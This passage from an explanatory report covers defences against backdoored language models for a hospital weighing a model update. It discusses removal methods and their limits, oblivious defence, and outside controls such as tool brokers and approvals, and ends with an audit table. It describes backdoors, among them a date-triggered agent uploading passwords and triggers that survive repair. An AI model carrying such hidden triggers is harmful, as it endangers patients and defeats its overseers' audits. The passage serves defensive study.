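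| Lin and colleagues, three models | The task (judging the sentiment of film reviews) | 96.6 | 4.4 | 73.8 |

These are large improvements on fine-tuning, and they make the pessimism that followed *Sleeper Agents* look somewhat dated. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) had already reported success against backdoors with unknown triggers. Its method trains a model to behave well while the defender disturbs its activations, but the defender needs a rough idea of the payload.

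Removing one backdoor successfully may not mean that the same method will remove another. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models and removed them one at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the backdoor that switches the language to German also suppressed the one that switches it to French. But backdoors that produce a fixed sentence usually survived the removal of other kinds, with attack success rates near 100%. A buyer who plants a dummy backdoor to test a removal method could therefore remove the dummy and leave the real one in place.

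A low attack success rate also covers only the triggers researchers tested. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that defences which neutralise the known trigger often leave a backdoor that quite different triggers can still activate. Li and colleagues tested a backdoored Llama 2 before any repair and found that altered or partial triggers brought out harmful answers 30% to 70% of the time.

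In the TrojAI programme's final report, Reese and colleagues stress the importance of redundant defences. Backdoor removal makes sense as one of them, but it shouldn't be the reason for accepting version 2. The repaired model is also a new checkpoint that needs its own audit.

### Removal without detection

In a few simple settings, a buyer can neutralize a backdoor without finding it, and can prove that this worked. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none.

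Their introductory example is a program P that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of questions. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and computes

P(P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u))

Suppose n is 100 and the question is 37 + 45. With u = 62, and working modulo 100, the program first computes 37 + 62 = 99 and 45 − 62 = 83, then 99 + 83 = 82, which is correct. The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common answer. A fault at exactly 37 + 45 doesn't matter, because the user almost never asks that question.

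Goldwasser and colleagues extend the idea to prediction models. A tax authority's fraud detector, for example, might contain a secret list of favoured people. If the correct score rose in a straight line with income, the authority could estimate the score at $50,000 by averaging those at $38,000 and $62,000, then repeat this with other random pairs. The researchers prove that more general versions work when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple functions such as shallow decision trees. These guarantees require only black-box access and hold however the attacker hid the backdoor. Input smoothing, by contrast, fails if the attacker has corrupted every input near the target.

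The hospital can't apply these proofs to version 2, because nobody knows of a simple formula relating a medical question to its correct answer. It could loosely imitate the method by rewording each request several times, but this comes with no guarantee, and a trigger that depends on the topic would still work. The original method is more promising for a narrow model that predicts a number, such as a patient's length of stay.

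### Accepting with limits

A buyer can also accept the remaining probability of a backdoor and reduce the harm it could do. Suppose an agent that can change patient records and backups could cost the hospital $500 million. At a risk of 9 in 10,000, the expected loss is $450,000. A better audit that cut the risk to 1.2 in 10,000 would reduce the expected loss to $60,000. With the original audit, read-only access might cut the possible harm to $20 million and the expected loss to $18,000. These dollar amounts are invented, and an average is a poor guide to a disaster that could kill patients, but limiting an agent's access can clearly be worth more than auditing it further.

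Matsuoka recommends controls that work outside the model, including the following:

- A separate program, the *tool broker*, checks each command against fixed rules about operations, destinations and amounts. The model can only propose commands.
- No agent has both unrestricted access to private data and an unrestricted way to send data out.
- Deletions, payments and messages to outsiders need independent approval.
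- Backups and logs sit where the agent's accounts cannot change them.

Either of the first two rules would have stopped the date-triggered agent from uploading passwords, even if nobody knew it had a backdoor. Written warnings to the model are much weaker. In a study Matsuoka cites of attacks that spread between agents, the most specific warning lowered the attack success rate from 65% to 37%. A sandbox stopped the full attack every time, but none of the 82 public configurations in the study had it switched on.

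Strict controls can make an agent less useful. CaMeL, a design that prevents untrusted data from directing an agent's actions, completed 67% of the tasks in one benchmark with its security guarantee in place. A hospital that finds its controls too restrictive will be tempted to add exceptions, and each exception increases the harm a backdoor could do.

Limiting a model's tools also cannot stop a payload that is part of the permitted work, such as a wrong dose in a letter or a security hole in requested code. A pharmacist or a code reviewer has to check for those.

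The limits should stay in place even after a trial period without incident, since a backdoor may be set to activate on a date that is still years away. The hospital also needs a way to withdraw the model quickly. Matsuoka points out that replacing the model may not end an incident if the agent's memory or settings contain harmful instructions, so the hospital must be able to rebuild those too.

### Minimum audits by stakes

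The table is inferred from the evidence on each method and is not a published standard. Each level includes the checks and limits of the levels above it in the table.

| Stakes | Example | Minimum audit | Limits to keep | If part of the audit is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Drafts text from public information, with no tools or private data | Hash and malware checks, question-by-question comparison with the previous version, and a few hundred requests with varied dates, users and languages | A person reads the output before use | Use another copy or model |
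| Medium | Reads patient records or writes code, and people approve its actions | Tests with the real agent software and tools, some at high temperature; one weight scan; comparison with a reference model if one exists | Tool broker, no open internet access, expert review | Remove the tools and private data, and treat as low stakes |
| High | Changes records or runs systems without approval for each step | Two or more weight inspections with different assumptions; an outside auditor with full access to weights and training records; replay of the final training stages and a random sample of earlier steps | Separate backups, and approval for anything irreversible | Reject, or restrict to medium-stakes use |
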